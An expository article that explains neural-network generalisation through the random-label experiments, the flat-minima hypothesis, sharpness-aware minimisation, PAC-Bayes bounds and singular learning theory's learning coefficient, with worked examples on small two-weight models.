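# Singular learning theory and flat minima as explanations of generalisation in neural networks

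## Why it is puzzling that large networks generalise

Singular learning theory and the flat-minima hypothesis are two explanations of why neural networks generalise, meaning that they predict well on data outside their training set. Generalisation is puzzling because large networks have enough parameters to memorise every training example, and memorising those examples does not help with new ones. Both explanations are geometric, based on the shape of the loss around the parameter values at which a network fits its data.

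### Parameters, losses and landscapes

A neural network is a function that turns an input into a prediction through layers of simple arithmetic. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as aeroplanes, frogs and trucks. The simplest of these networks takes in a photograph as 2,352 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 28 by 28 pixels. Each of its 512 hidden units multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the results plus a constant, and passes the sum through a rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. A final layer computes ten scores, one per class, as weighted sums of the 512 outputs, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

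A network's activations are the intermediate values it computes for a given input. Here they are the outputs of the 512 hidden units, and they change with every photograph. The parameters, or weights, are the multipliers and constants that training adjusts, and they stay fixed after training. This network has 1,204,224 multipliers into the hidden layer, 5,120 out of it and 522 constants, so the number of parameters d is 1,209,866.

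A loss function scores a prediction against the right answer, with lower scores for better predictions. The training loss is the average score over the n training examples. The population loss is the expected score over the whole distribution that examples come from. Nobody has access to that distribution, so practitioners estimate the population loss on a test set of examples they kept out of training. The difference between the training loss and the population loss is the generalisation gap, which Zhang and colleagues call generalisation error. In singular learning theory, generalisation error instead means how far a trained model's predictions on new data fall short of the true distribution.

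With the training data fixed, the training loss is a function of the parameters alone, called the loss landscape. With two parameters, it can be pictured as terrain whose height is the loss. With 1.2 million, that picture is less reliable, but the same terms are used. A minimum is a point from which no small step lowers the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature at a point. Each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature along one direction, and is large where the loss rises steeply and zero where the loss is flat to second order. In trained networks, a few eigenvalues are typically large and most are close to zero, according to Huang and Deng (2026) in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

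Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples, takes a short step downhill, and repeats with another batch. It ends at a single setting of the parameters. Bayesian statisticians instead start with a prior, a probability distribution over parameter settings chosen before seeing any data. They multiply the prior probability of each setting by the probability that this setting gives to the observed data, then rescale the products to add up to one. The result is the posterior, a distribution over settings that becomes more concentrated as data accumulate. Singular learning theory describes posteriors, so anyone who applies it to real networks has to account for the difference between a posterior and the single setting that SGD finds.

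### The random-label experiment

Statistical learning theory had an account of generalisation long before deep learning. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes it as an account of a whole class of functions, such as all the functions that one network can compute as its weights vary. The capacity of a class measures how flexibly it can fit any possible training sample. If the capacity is small relative to the amount of data, then with high probability every function in the class, including the one training picks, has a training error close to its true error, which is its expected error on new data. Theorists call this uniform convergence.

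Learning theorists have two main ways of measuring the capacity of a class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is how well, on average, the best function in the class can match labels drawn by coin flip. Both are very large for neural networks. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the period, argues that if the VC results for networks are roughly tight, even a network with 100,000 parameters should do nothing useful on new data. Meanwhile, networks with tens of millions of parameters were winning image-recognition contests. Many theorists hoped that training might reach only a small and simple part of what a network can express, and that measuring the capacity of that part would let them keep the old explanation of generalisation.

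Zhang and colleagues tested this hope on CIFAR10, a dataset with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", and nothing about the picture could predict its label. They kept the images, architectures, optimiser and optimiser settings the same. The figures below are percentages of correct answers with the standard measures against memorisation switched off, and guessing would give 10%.

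| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

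The networks fitted random labels almost as easily as the true ones, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training set and 0.11% on the test set. The networks could also fit training sets whose images were pure noise.

When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of scrambled labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. A single network could therefore memorise the false labels and still learn patterns from the true ones.

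The two halves of the table share a class of functions and a training procedure. Any measure computed from these alone, such as a parameter count, has the same value in both halves, so it cannot distinguish the network that gets 86% on new images from the one that gets 10%. Worst-case bounds fail because they must hold for every possible labelling, including random labels, where the gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points. They must therefore allow a gap at least that wide, which makes them of very little use for estimating the true error. Arguing that training reaches only a small part of the class does not help, since training evidently reached the memorising functions too.

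A network does not have to be large to memorise its training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network can fit any labels on n inputs with 2n weights plus one for each input coordinate. They project the inputs onto a line where each has a different position, and give each input its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that position. The leftmost input then activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so they can solve for the outgoing weights one at a time.

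Explicit regularisation helps networks generalise, sometimes a lot, but does not fully explain why they do. It includes techniques that discourage overfitting, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Switching all of them off lowered the ImageNet network's test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still nearly six hundred times better than guessing. With dropout and weight decay switched on, the same network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

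A subtler repair restricts the class to functions that training finds on sensible data, which excludes those that memorise. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed problems where this also fails. They kept only the classifiers that gradient descent produces and whose test error is below some small ε, and proved that the tightest two-sided uniform-convergence bound on that set still exceeds 1 − ε. The result covers only these constructed problems, so the repair may still work on others.

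The classical theorems still hold. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that low capacity is required to guarantee generalisation on every possible data distribution, but a network can do well on the distributions it actually meets without that guarantee. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and denies that there was ever much of a puzzle. He concedes that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail to explain generalisation in these networks, but argues that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are decades old, explain it well. Those bounds depend on how much prior weight the chosen function had, not on how many other functions the class contains. He also reproduces the noisy-label result with a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model with a prior directly over functions), which fits the corrupted labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well.

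Wilson is probably right that the behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks. But his reply shifts the question to why training should find functions that deserve a high prior weight, since nothing in the training loss rules out a function that gets every training image right and every test image wrong. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues showed that SGD started from zero converges to the perfect fit with the smallest weights, as measured by the sum of their squares. Even there, small weights were a poor predictor of generalisation. On a dataset of handwritten digits, a change in preprocessing halved the test error while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

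### Many settings, one function

Many functions fit the same training data, and each can be produced by many parameter settings. Swapping two hidden units in the example network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged because the final layer adds up the same terms in a different order. With 512 hidden units, there are more than 10^1166 such orderings.

The parameters of a ReLU network can also change continuously without changing the function it computes. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the effect on the final scores. Varying c for any one unit therefore traces a curve of constant loss through parameter space. The network's minima lie along such curves rather than at isolated points, and Huang and Deng describe them as connected valleys.

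The model f(x) = abx has only two weights, so it is small enough to draw. The weight a leads into a single hidden unit without a rectifier, and b leads out of it. The inputs are scaled so that the average of x² is 1, and the loss is the squared error.

Suppose first that the target is f(x) = x. The population loss is the average of (abx − x)², which equals (ab − 1)². It is zero wherever ab = 1, which is a hyperbola with two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The points (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 1/10) all lie on it and compute the same function. The curve is smooth, and the only way to move from a point on it without increasing the loss is along the curve, raising one weight while lowering the other.

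Now let the target be zero for every input. The loss becomes a²b², which is zero when a = 0 or b = 0, so the minima are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Away from the origin, a point can move along its own axis without raising the loss, much as on the hyperbola. At the origin it can move along either axis, but not along both at once, since a step to (0.1, 0.1) raises the loss to 0.0001. No smooth change of coordinates turns the crossing into a single curve.

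Mathematicians call this freedom degeneracy, meaning that parameters can move in some directions with little or no change in loss. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, distinguishes it from mere symmetry in the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. The rescaling of ReLU units is available more or less everywhere, and he considers it rather boring on its own. The interesting degeneracy varies from one region of the loss landscape to another, because different solutions leave different amounts of freedom. In the two-weight model, for example, the target alone determines whether the minima form a hyperbola or a cross, while the formula and parameter count stay the same. Unlike capacity, the geometry of the minima can therefore change when the labels change.

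Researchers have proposed three answers to the puzzle. The flat-minima account holds that training ends in regions where the loss rises only slowly as the parameters move, and that networks from such regions predict better because their behaviour does not depend on precise weights. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, instead of curvature uses the rate at which the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the tolerated loss falls. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) takes this rate, called the learning coefficient, to be the right count of a network's effective parameters. The main rival account holds that networks generalise because they favour simple functions among all those that fit the data. *Deep lifts* (2026) examines how much of this preference remains when the parameters are drawn at random from all those that fit the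 training labels.

All three concern parameters or the functions they produce. A further question is whether a network whose loss barely changes when its weights change also has an output that barely changes when its activations change.

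## The case that flat minima generalise better

The argument for flat minima is based on how much precision the weights need. If the loss barely changes when a weight moves from 0.73 to 0.7, dropping the second decimal place has little effect on the network's performance. A network with many such weights holds less information about its training set than its parameter count suggests, which leaves less room for memorised labels.

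### Fewer bits per weight

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed this argument in *Flat Minima* (1997). They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space where the error stays almost constant. They measured complexity by description length, the number of bits needed to write down the weights accurately enough to keep the error low. Wang and Roberts summarise the rest of the argument in *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) as an appeal to Occam's razor, in which flatter solutions are less complex and so should generalise better.

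Suppose the loss for a single weight θ is ½hθ², where h is the curvature. If the loss can rise by up to t from its minimum, θ can lie anywhere in an interval of width 2√(2t/h). Reducing the curvature by a factor of 100 makes this interval ten times wider, so specifying θ to within it takes 3.3 fewer bits.

Short descriptions help because there are few of them. If the code is fixed before seeing any data, at most 2^5,000 networks, or about 10^1,505, can have 5,000-bit descriptions. A network with a true error rate of 7% gets 50,000 independent training examples right with probability 0.93^50,000, or about 10^−1,576. The chance that any of the 10^1,505 candidates has a true error rate of 7% or more and still fits the whole training set is therefore below 10^−70. So if training finds a network with no training errors and a 5,000-bit description, its true error is almost certainly under 7%.

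Specifying a network's weights in only 5,000 bits is difficult. Even at one bit per weight, a network with 1.2 million weights would need 1.2 million bits, and the same calculation would then give no guarantee. Most of the weights have to be so loosely constrained that almost any value will do, so that specifying them takes almost no bits. This is at least conceivable, because most Hessian eigenvalues in trained networks are close to zero. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also built a training method that searched for flat regions, and reported that it beat ordinary training and weight decay at predicting stock prices.

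### Shifted losses and noisy weights

A more popular argument treats the test loss as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar et al., 2017) illustrates this with a sketch of the two curves. At the bottom of a wide valley in the training curve, the test loss is still low, but at the bottom of a narrow valley it may be much higher. If the shift is s and the curvature is h, the extra test loss is ½hs², which is proportional to the curvature.

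This assumes that the two curves have the same shape and that s is about the same size at sharp and flat minima. The second assumption fails in the textbook case, where a statistical model is correct, has a single best setting, and uses the negative log-probability as its loss. The best setting on n examples then misses the true one by a random amount with variance of roughly 1/(nh), so the shift is smaller in a steeper valley. Substituting this variance for s² gives an expected extra loss of ½h × 1/(nh) = 1/(2n), so the curvature cancels out. The argument may still work for neural networks, which are not the textbook case, but this sketch does not establish that it does.

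PAC-Bayes bounds, which Wilson thinks already explain generalisation, make the link to flatness without assuming any shift. They apply to a network with random noise added to its weights. Let w be the trained weights and w₀ a reference point chosen before seeing the data, such as the initial weights. Let z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every weight, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1. A standard form of the bound, due to David McAllester and Andreas Maurer, then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples:

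average population loss at w + z ≤ average training loss at w + z + √[ ( ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ]

The averages are over the noise. The first term on the right measures how well the network fits its training data when noise is added to its weights. For a smooth loss and small noise, it exceeds the ordinary training loss by about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The fraction ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²) is a penalty for how far training moved the weights, relative to the scale of the noise. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a Gaussian centred on w and one centred on w₀. This divergence can also be read as a description length, the extra information needed to specify the trained weights at the precision the noise allows. The logarithm accounts for the confidence level and is usually small. Dividing by 2n makes everything under the root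 shrink as data accumulate.

Suppose training moved the weights a distance of 20 on 50,000 examples, with δ at 0.01. The square root is 0.45 with noise of σ = 0.1 and 0.22 with σ = 0.2, so doubling the noise halves the penalty if the network still fits as well. At a sharp minimum, the same doubling would raise the first term, and the bound might not improve.

The bound has limits as an explanation. It covers the noisy network rather than the trained one, σ must be fixed in advance (or chosen from a short list, which loosens the bound slightly), and a flat minimum far from w₀ can still have a poor bound. Variational learning trains the noise along with the weights. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, say that PAC-Bayes bounds and description length can explain part of its success.

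### Why training might end in flat regions

Flat minima can explain generalisation only if training finds them. The simplest reason to expect that it does is that gradient descent can't settle in a minimum that is too sharp for its step size η, also called the learning rate. On the loss ½hθ² the slope is hθ, so one step moves θ to θ − ηhθ, which is (1 − ηh)θ. The distance to the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, so h must be below 2/η. If ηh is 1.5, each step overshoots and lands on the other side at half the distance. If it is 2.5, each step lands one and a half times as far away, and θ escapes. With many weights, motion along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-weight problem, so the largest eigenvalue must be below 2/η.

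In the two-weight model with target f(x) = x, the curvature across the valley of minima is 2(a² + b²). That is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 1/10). With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first point and is thrown out of the second. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, use the same loss as an example and identify (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as its flat solutions. (All these points compute the same function, which is the root of the rescaling objection to flatness.)

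In real networks, the largest eigenvalue tends to rise while gradient descent is stable until it reaches 2/η. It then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability. MacDonald and Vidal (2026) note in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* that training deep networks frequently violates the 2/η condition. A large step size therefore limits the curvature only loosely, and training spends a good deal of time above the limit.

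The noise in SGD is a second reason. The slope on a random batch differs from the slope on the full training set, and the difference is larger for smaller batches. A common approximation treats SGD as a particle being shaken at a temperature that rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. Among minima of equal depth, the time the particle spends near each one is proportional to one over the square root of the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If two basins are alike except that one has a hundredth of the curvature in a single direction, the particle spends ten times as long in that one. The formula breaks down along a flat valley, where an eigenvalue is zero. Huang and Deng add that the noise lines up with the steep directions, which makes sharp minima easier to leave.

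Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, tested the temperature explanation by controlling the noise separately from the learning rate. In theory, reducing the noise to 0.39 times its normal size while raising the learning rate from 0.002 to about 0.013 leaves the temperature unchanged, so test accuracy should stay the same. In their experiments, the higher learning rate gave better test accuracy, and the same held across the range they tried, so temperature may be part of the explanation but clearly isn't all of it.

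Their own explanation, published in *Neural Networks* in 2026, is that instability drives training towards flatter regions. The two-weight model with target zero, where the loss is a²b², illustrates this, and the 2024 version uses this loss starting from a = −0.1 and b = 10. The steepest direction there is almost exactly along a, with a curvature of about 200, so training is stable only if the learning rate is below 0.01. At a slightly larger rate of 0.011, a jumps from −0.1 to 0.12 and then to −0.144, overshooting further each time. But as a grows, the slope along b grows too, and b starts to shrink. Once b is below about 9.5, the curvature is low enough for this learning rate to be stable, and a can settle to zero at a flatter minimum than the one training started beside.

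While this happens, the direction of greatest curvature tilts away from the a axis, whereas below the limit it tilts towards that axis. Wang and Roberts call this the rotational polarity of eigenvectors. They observed the same reversal in a network trained on pictures of clothing, where the rotation changed direction as soon as they cut the learning rate to a fifth partway through an instability. In the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, Wang describes the rotations as a concrete mechanism that helps explain why networks generalise so well.

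The proof that instability leads to flatness relies on an assumption beyond gradient descent itself. Wang and Roberts model the logarithm of a measure of higher-order curvature as a random walk, with up and down equally likely and larger steps when the value is high. Suppose the step size is 1 at the starting value, 1.2 one unit above it and 0.8 one unit below. Going up and then down ends 0.2 below the start, and so does going down and then up. Two steps up end 2.2 above and two steps down end 1.8 below, so three of the four equally likely paths finish lower, while the average stays the same. In this model a typical run gets flatter and a few get much sharper. Full-batch gradient descent has no randomness, so the random walk is an assumption, which Wang and Roberts support with measurements.

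The experiments are stronger evidence that high learning rates improve generalisation than that flatness does. On a 5,000-image subset of CIFAR10, with no batch noise, validation accuracy stayed level for learning rates below the stability limit and rose sharply above it. Networks that spent longer at a high rate before switching to a low one ended with a lower maximum Hessian eigenvalue and better test accuracy. On the full dataset, raising the rate from 0.1 to 3.2 increased the accuracy of a 19-layer network from 67.1% to 73.6%, and that of a 20-layer residual network, trained on an enlarged version of the data, from 83.7% to 87.3%. Training diverged at 6.4. But a higher learning rate changes many things besides curvature. In the 2024 version, Wang and Roberts reported that how much the eigenvectors rotated sometimes predicted generalisation better than the maximum eigenvalue.

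### Large batches and sharpness-aware minimisation

Experiments on batch size made flat minima popular again. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on images and speech, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly. On CIFAR10, a shallow convolutional network reached 80.0% test accuracy with small batches and 77.3% with large ones. On CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, a deeper network reached 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones.

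Keskar et al. (2017) measured sharpness as the largest relative increase in training loss within a small box around the final weights. It was one to two orders of magnitude higher for networks trained with large batches than for those trained with small batches. This fitted the explanation that small batches make SGD noisier, the noise pushes it out of sharp minima, and the flat minima where it ends up generalise better.

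One weakness of the comparison is that large batches mean far fewer updates for the same number of passes through the data. Elad Hoffer, Itay Hubara and Daniel Soudry showed in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) that adjusting the learning rate and training for more steps could close the gap, so large batches don't have to generalise worse. Keskar's correlation between sharpness and test error still holds, but the correlation alone cannot show whether either causes the other.

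A more direct test is to search for flatness on purpose. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021 with a PAC-Bayes bound as motivation, tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding that highest point exactly would be too expensive, so each update takes two steps:

1. Compute the gradient at w and move a distance ρ straight uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient.
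2. Compute the gradient at this new point, go back to w, and take an ordinary descent step using the new gradient.

SAM computes two gradients per update, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. To first order, the loss at the uphill point is the loss at w plus ρ times the length of the gradient, so SAM penalises steep points as well as high loss. In the two-weight model with target f(x) = x, the gradient has length 2|ab − 1|√(a² + b²). Of two points with the same loss on the valley wall, the one with the smaller a² + b² has the smaller penalty, so SAM drifts along the valley towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

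In the first tests, SAM reduced a wide residual network's test error from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR100. On ImageNet, the error of a 50-layer residual network trained for 400 passes through the data fell from 22.3% to 20.9%. It is less certain whether SAM improved these networks by finding flatter minima, and later tests have complicated that explanation.

### Theorems about small networks

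Proofs exist for a few models simple enough to analyse, and matrix sensing is the clearest case. The task is to recover a large low-rank matrix from random linear measurements by writing it as a product of two factors with many more columns than necessary. This is the two-weight model with matrices in place of numbers. Many products fit the measurements, but most are wrong. Wu and colleagues present a proof that, with enough measurements, the solutions with the smallest Hessian trace recover the true matrix exactly with high probability. A similar result holds for a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input.

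Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, extend this to a broader class that includes ReLU networks. Their labels come from a multi-index model, so each label depends on only a few directions in the input. The inputs are Gaussian, there are as many training examples as input coordinates, and the network has at least as many hidden units as examples, so it can fit the data with solutions that generalise well or badly. They again measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian of the training loss. Rescaling can make any of these solutions flatter without changing its predictions, so the question is whether it can make a solution that generalises badly as flat as the flattest one.

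Rescaling cannot make one natural kind of bad solution, in which the hidden units point in the wrong directions, as flat as the flattest solution. For ReLU networks, even the most favourable rescaling leaves the trace at least √n times its minimum, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about 100.

The second theorem covers all solutions, but it needs stronger assumptions. The labels must be a sum of functions that each depend on one direction of the input, with little noise, and the network must be able to approximate them well. Any solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum then has a population loss that goes to zero as n grows. This supports the folklore only for the flattest solutions. If two solutions both have traces far from the minimum, the flatter one may well generalise worse. The theorem also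 doesn't establish whether SGD reaches a low enough trace for the result to apply.

The choice of loss function matters too. In theory, flat solutions cannot overfit when a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one numerical input is trained on squared error with noisy labels. If the largest Hessian eigenvalue is below 2/η, where η is the step size, the network's output cannot bend enough in the interior of the data to pass through every noisy label. Wu and colleagues show this with 30 noisy points and 1,000 hidden units, where larger step sizes give functions with fewer straight pieces.

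Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved that this guarantee fails for logistic loss, the usual choice for classification. Logistic loss flattens out as a prediction becomes more confident. For n points spaced evenly between −1 and 1, with any labels, even random ones, some network classifies every point correctly with a confidence score of γ and has a largest Hessian eigenvalue of at most a constant times (n²γ + 1)e^−γ. A network can therefore memorise noise and still have an arbitrarily flat minimum if γ is large enough. With 100 points, that expression is about 4.5 when γ is 10 and about 3 × 10^−8 when γ is 30.

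This is a direct counterexample to "flat implies good". The useless solution really is flat, because the network's predictions are so confident that small changes to its weights do not alter any of its answers. The counterexample does not depend on rescaling, which can make a good solution look sharp.

Gradient descent did not end up at such solutions in Qiao and Wang's simulations, especially with more data. They also proved a result that helps explain why flatness can still work. It covers the region between the leftmost and rightmost points where the true label is genuinely uncertain. A flat solution's excess error there shrinks at about n^(−2/5), close to the best possible rate, provided that the weights do not grow too fast with n, the outputs stay bounded, and the network fits the training data in that region at least as well as the true function does. The theorem depends on flatness,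 but it also needs these other conditions to rule out the overconfident networks, and the proof does not show that gradient descent will meet those conditions.

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* that flatness still implies generalisation for networks with several inputs, but at a rate that deteriorates exponentially as the number of inputs grows. Each photograph in the random-label experiment has 2,352 inputs, so a guarantee from flatness alone puts no useful limit on the error there.

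## The case from singular learning theory

Curvature fully describes a minimum only if the loss around it is shaped like a bowl. The minima of the two-weight model form a hyperbola or a cross, and those of real networks are more complicated. The learning coefficient applies to all of these shapes, and singular learning theory relates it to how well a model predicts, but only for Bayesian learners with very large datasets.

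### Regular and singular models

The theory treats a network as a family of probability distributions, one for each setting w of the parameters. If the network outputs a number, the theory takes that number as the centre of a bell curve of possible answers, so minimising squared error is the same as maximising the probability of the data.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameter settings always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite at every setting, and singular otherwise. The matrix measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move, so if it is positive definite, a small step in any direction changes the predictions to first order.

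The two-weight model fails both conditions. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) give the same function, and the Fisher information matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), so its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 everywhere. The matrix maps the vector (a, −b) to zero, and this vector is tangent to the hyperbola of equivalent settings. Murfet and colleagues proved that the determinant is also zero for ReLU networks with a hidden layer, at every setting where some hidden unit has a non-zero weight or bias. Watanabe also lists mixtures, hidden Markov models and, in general, any model with layers or hidden variables as singular.

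Statisticians often analyse a posterior with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the loss near its minimum with a quadratic. With n examples, the approximate posterior in a direction with curvature h is a bell curve with width proportional to 1/√(nh). The product of the widths in all d directions is proportional to n^(−d/2)/√(h₁h₂…h_d). At (1, 1) in the two-weight model with target f(x) = x, the curvatures are 4 and 0, so the formula divides by zero. Adding a small number to each curvature avoids the error, but the answer then depends on the number chosen. The essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* objects that this also hides the directions in which the network has fewer effective parameters.

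The same approximation leads to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a model by its total training loss plus a penalty of (d/2) log n. Lower scores are better. For the example network, with 1,209,866 parameters and 50,000 training images, the penalty is about 6.5 million nats (units of natural-log probability). Guessing each label at random scores only about 115,000 nats, so the network would score worse than guessing even if it gave every training label a probability of 1. Murfet and colleagues point out that BIC would reject almost any deep network for this reason, but that its derivation is valid only for regular models.

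### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose population loss is within ε of the minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply Watanabe's law for this volume to a small ball around a single minimum. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the positive integer m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. When λ is measured over the whole parameter space, it depends on both the model and the data distribution. The value around a single minimum is called the local learning coefficient (LLC).

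In a regular model, the loss near the minimum is a sum of d squares. Each direction then allows a range of values proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), with λ = d/2 and m = 1. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as a description length. When m = 1, specifying the parameters takes λ more bits each time an already small tolerance ε is halved.

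The difference is already large with two parameters. On the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1, the bowl a² + b² and the two-weight loss for target zero, a²b², both have a minimum value of zero. The bowl reaches it at a single point and a²b² reaches it along two crossing lines, so neither set of minima has any area.

For the bowl, the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε, so its area is πε. At ε = 10⁻⁴ that is 0.000314. For the cross, the condition a²b² < ε means that |ab| < √ε. The region consists of a strip along each axis that widens towards the origin, and integrating gives

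V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε (−log ε)

At ε = 10⁻⁴ this is 0.224, about 700 times the bowl's area. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the cross's area is 0.032, about 10,000 times the bowl's area of 0.00000314.

For small ε the logarithmic term dominates, so the cross has λ = ½ and m = 2, while the bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1. The logarithm comes from the point where the axes cross. Around a point on one axis away from the origin, the region is a strip with area proportional to √ε, so λ is still ½ but m is 1. The hyperbola for the target f(x) = x also has λ = ½ and m = 1.

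Changing the target from x to zero therefore changes only the multiplicity in this model, but in other models it can also change λ. Suppose the network computes f(x) = ab²x. With target x, the loss is (ab² − 1)² and λ is ½. With target zero, the loss is a²b⁴, which Lau and colleagues use as an example with λ = ¼. The lower λ means that more of the parameter space has a loss close to zero for the simpler target.

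Murfet and colleagues looked for this effect in ReLU networks with 21 parameters. Their estimate of λ rose from 0.526 to 0.555 as the true function went from three hidden units to five. A regular model of that size would have a λ of 10.5. The rise agrees with the theory, but it is weak evidence because it is about as large as the standard deviation of the first estimate (0.027).

### Calculating λ

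Watanabe's definition of λ uses a zeta function, which averages powers of the loss over the prior φ:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

K(w) is the population loss minus its minimum. For positive z the integral is finite. For negative z, K(w)^z becomes very large near the minima, and whether the integral stays finite depends on how much volume lies near them. The function extends to all complex numbers except at poles, where it becomes infinite. The poles all lie on the negative real axis, and the one closest to zero is at −λ. Its order, the number of times the factor z + λ appears in the denominator, is m.

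For the cross with a uniform prior on the square, the integral is 1/(2z + 1)², which has a pole of order 2 at z = −½. This agrees with the area calculation.

In polar coordinates, the bowl's loss is r² and the area element is r dr dθ. Near the minimum, the integral of r^(2z) × r is proportional to 1/(2z + 2), so the pole is at z = −1.

Polar coordinates are a simple case of resolution of singularities. A loss is analytic if it equals its own power series around each point. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable change of variables turns any analytic loss into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)…u_d^(2k_d), in each patch of the new coordinates. The change also multiplies the volume element by |u₁^(h₁)…u_d^(h_d)| and by a smooth positive function. Each variable with k above zero gives a candidate value (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest candidate over all patches is λ, and m is the largest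 number of variables that attain it in one patch. For the bowl, r has k = 1 and h = 1, which gives 1. The cross is already a product of even powers, and each of its variables gives ½.

More than one change of variables works, but they all give the same λ. It is always a rational number and never exceeds d/2 if the prior is positive at the minima.

*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) lists rules that sometimes avoid the full calculation of λ. If two losses depend on separate parameters, the λ of their sum is the sum of their λ values, and the λ of their product is the smaller of the two.

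His 2012 paper gives the example of a small neural network with three parameters, where the loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Writing u for ab + c turns the loss into u² + a²b⁴. The rules give ½ for u² and the smaller of ½ and ¼ for a²b⁴, so λ is ¾. This differs from both half the number of parameters, which is 1½, and half the number of non-zero Hessian eigenvalues at the origin, which is ½.

Mathematicians have found the learning coefficient, λ, for several families of small models. Nobody can carry out the resolution of singularities for a large trained network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling.

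### What λ predicts

Watanabe's results concern the free energy and the generalisation error. The free energy F is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the training data, averaged over the prior.

A rough argument connects it to volume. If a setting's loss exceeds the minimum L by ε, it makes n examples less probable by a factor of e^(−nε). Settings with an excess well above 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the average probability is about e^(−nL) × V(1/n). Substituting the volume law and taking minus the logarithm gives

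F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Watanabe proved that this formula is exact up to a random term that stays bounded as n grows, where L is the training loss at a parameter setting that minimises the population loss. For a regular model, λ is d/2 and the formula reduces to BIC.

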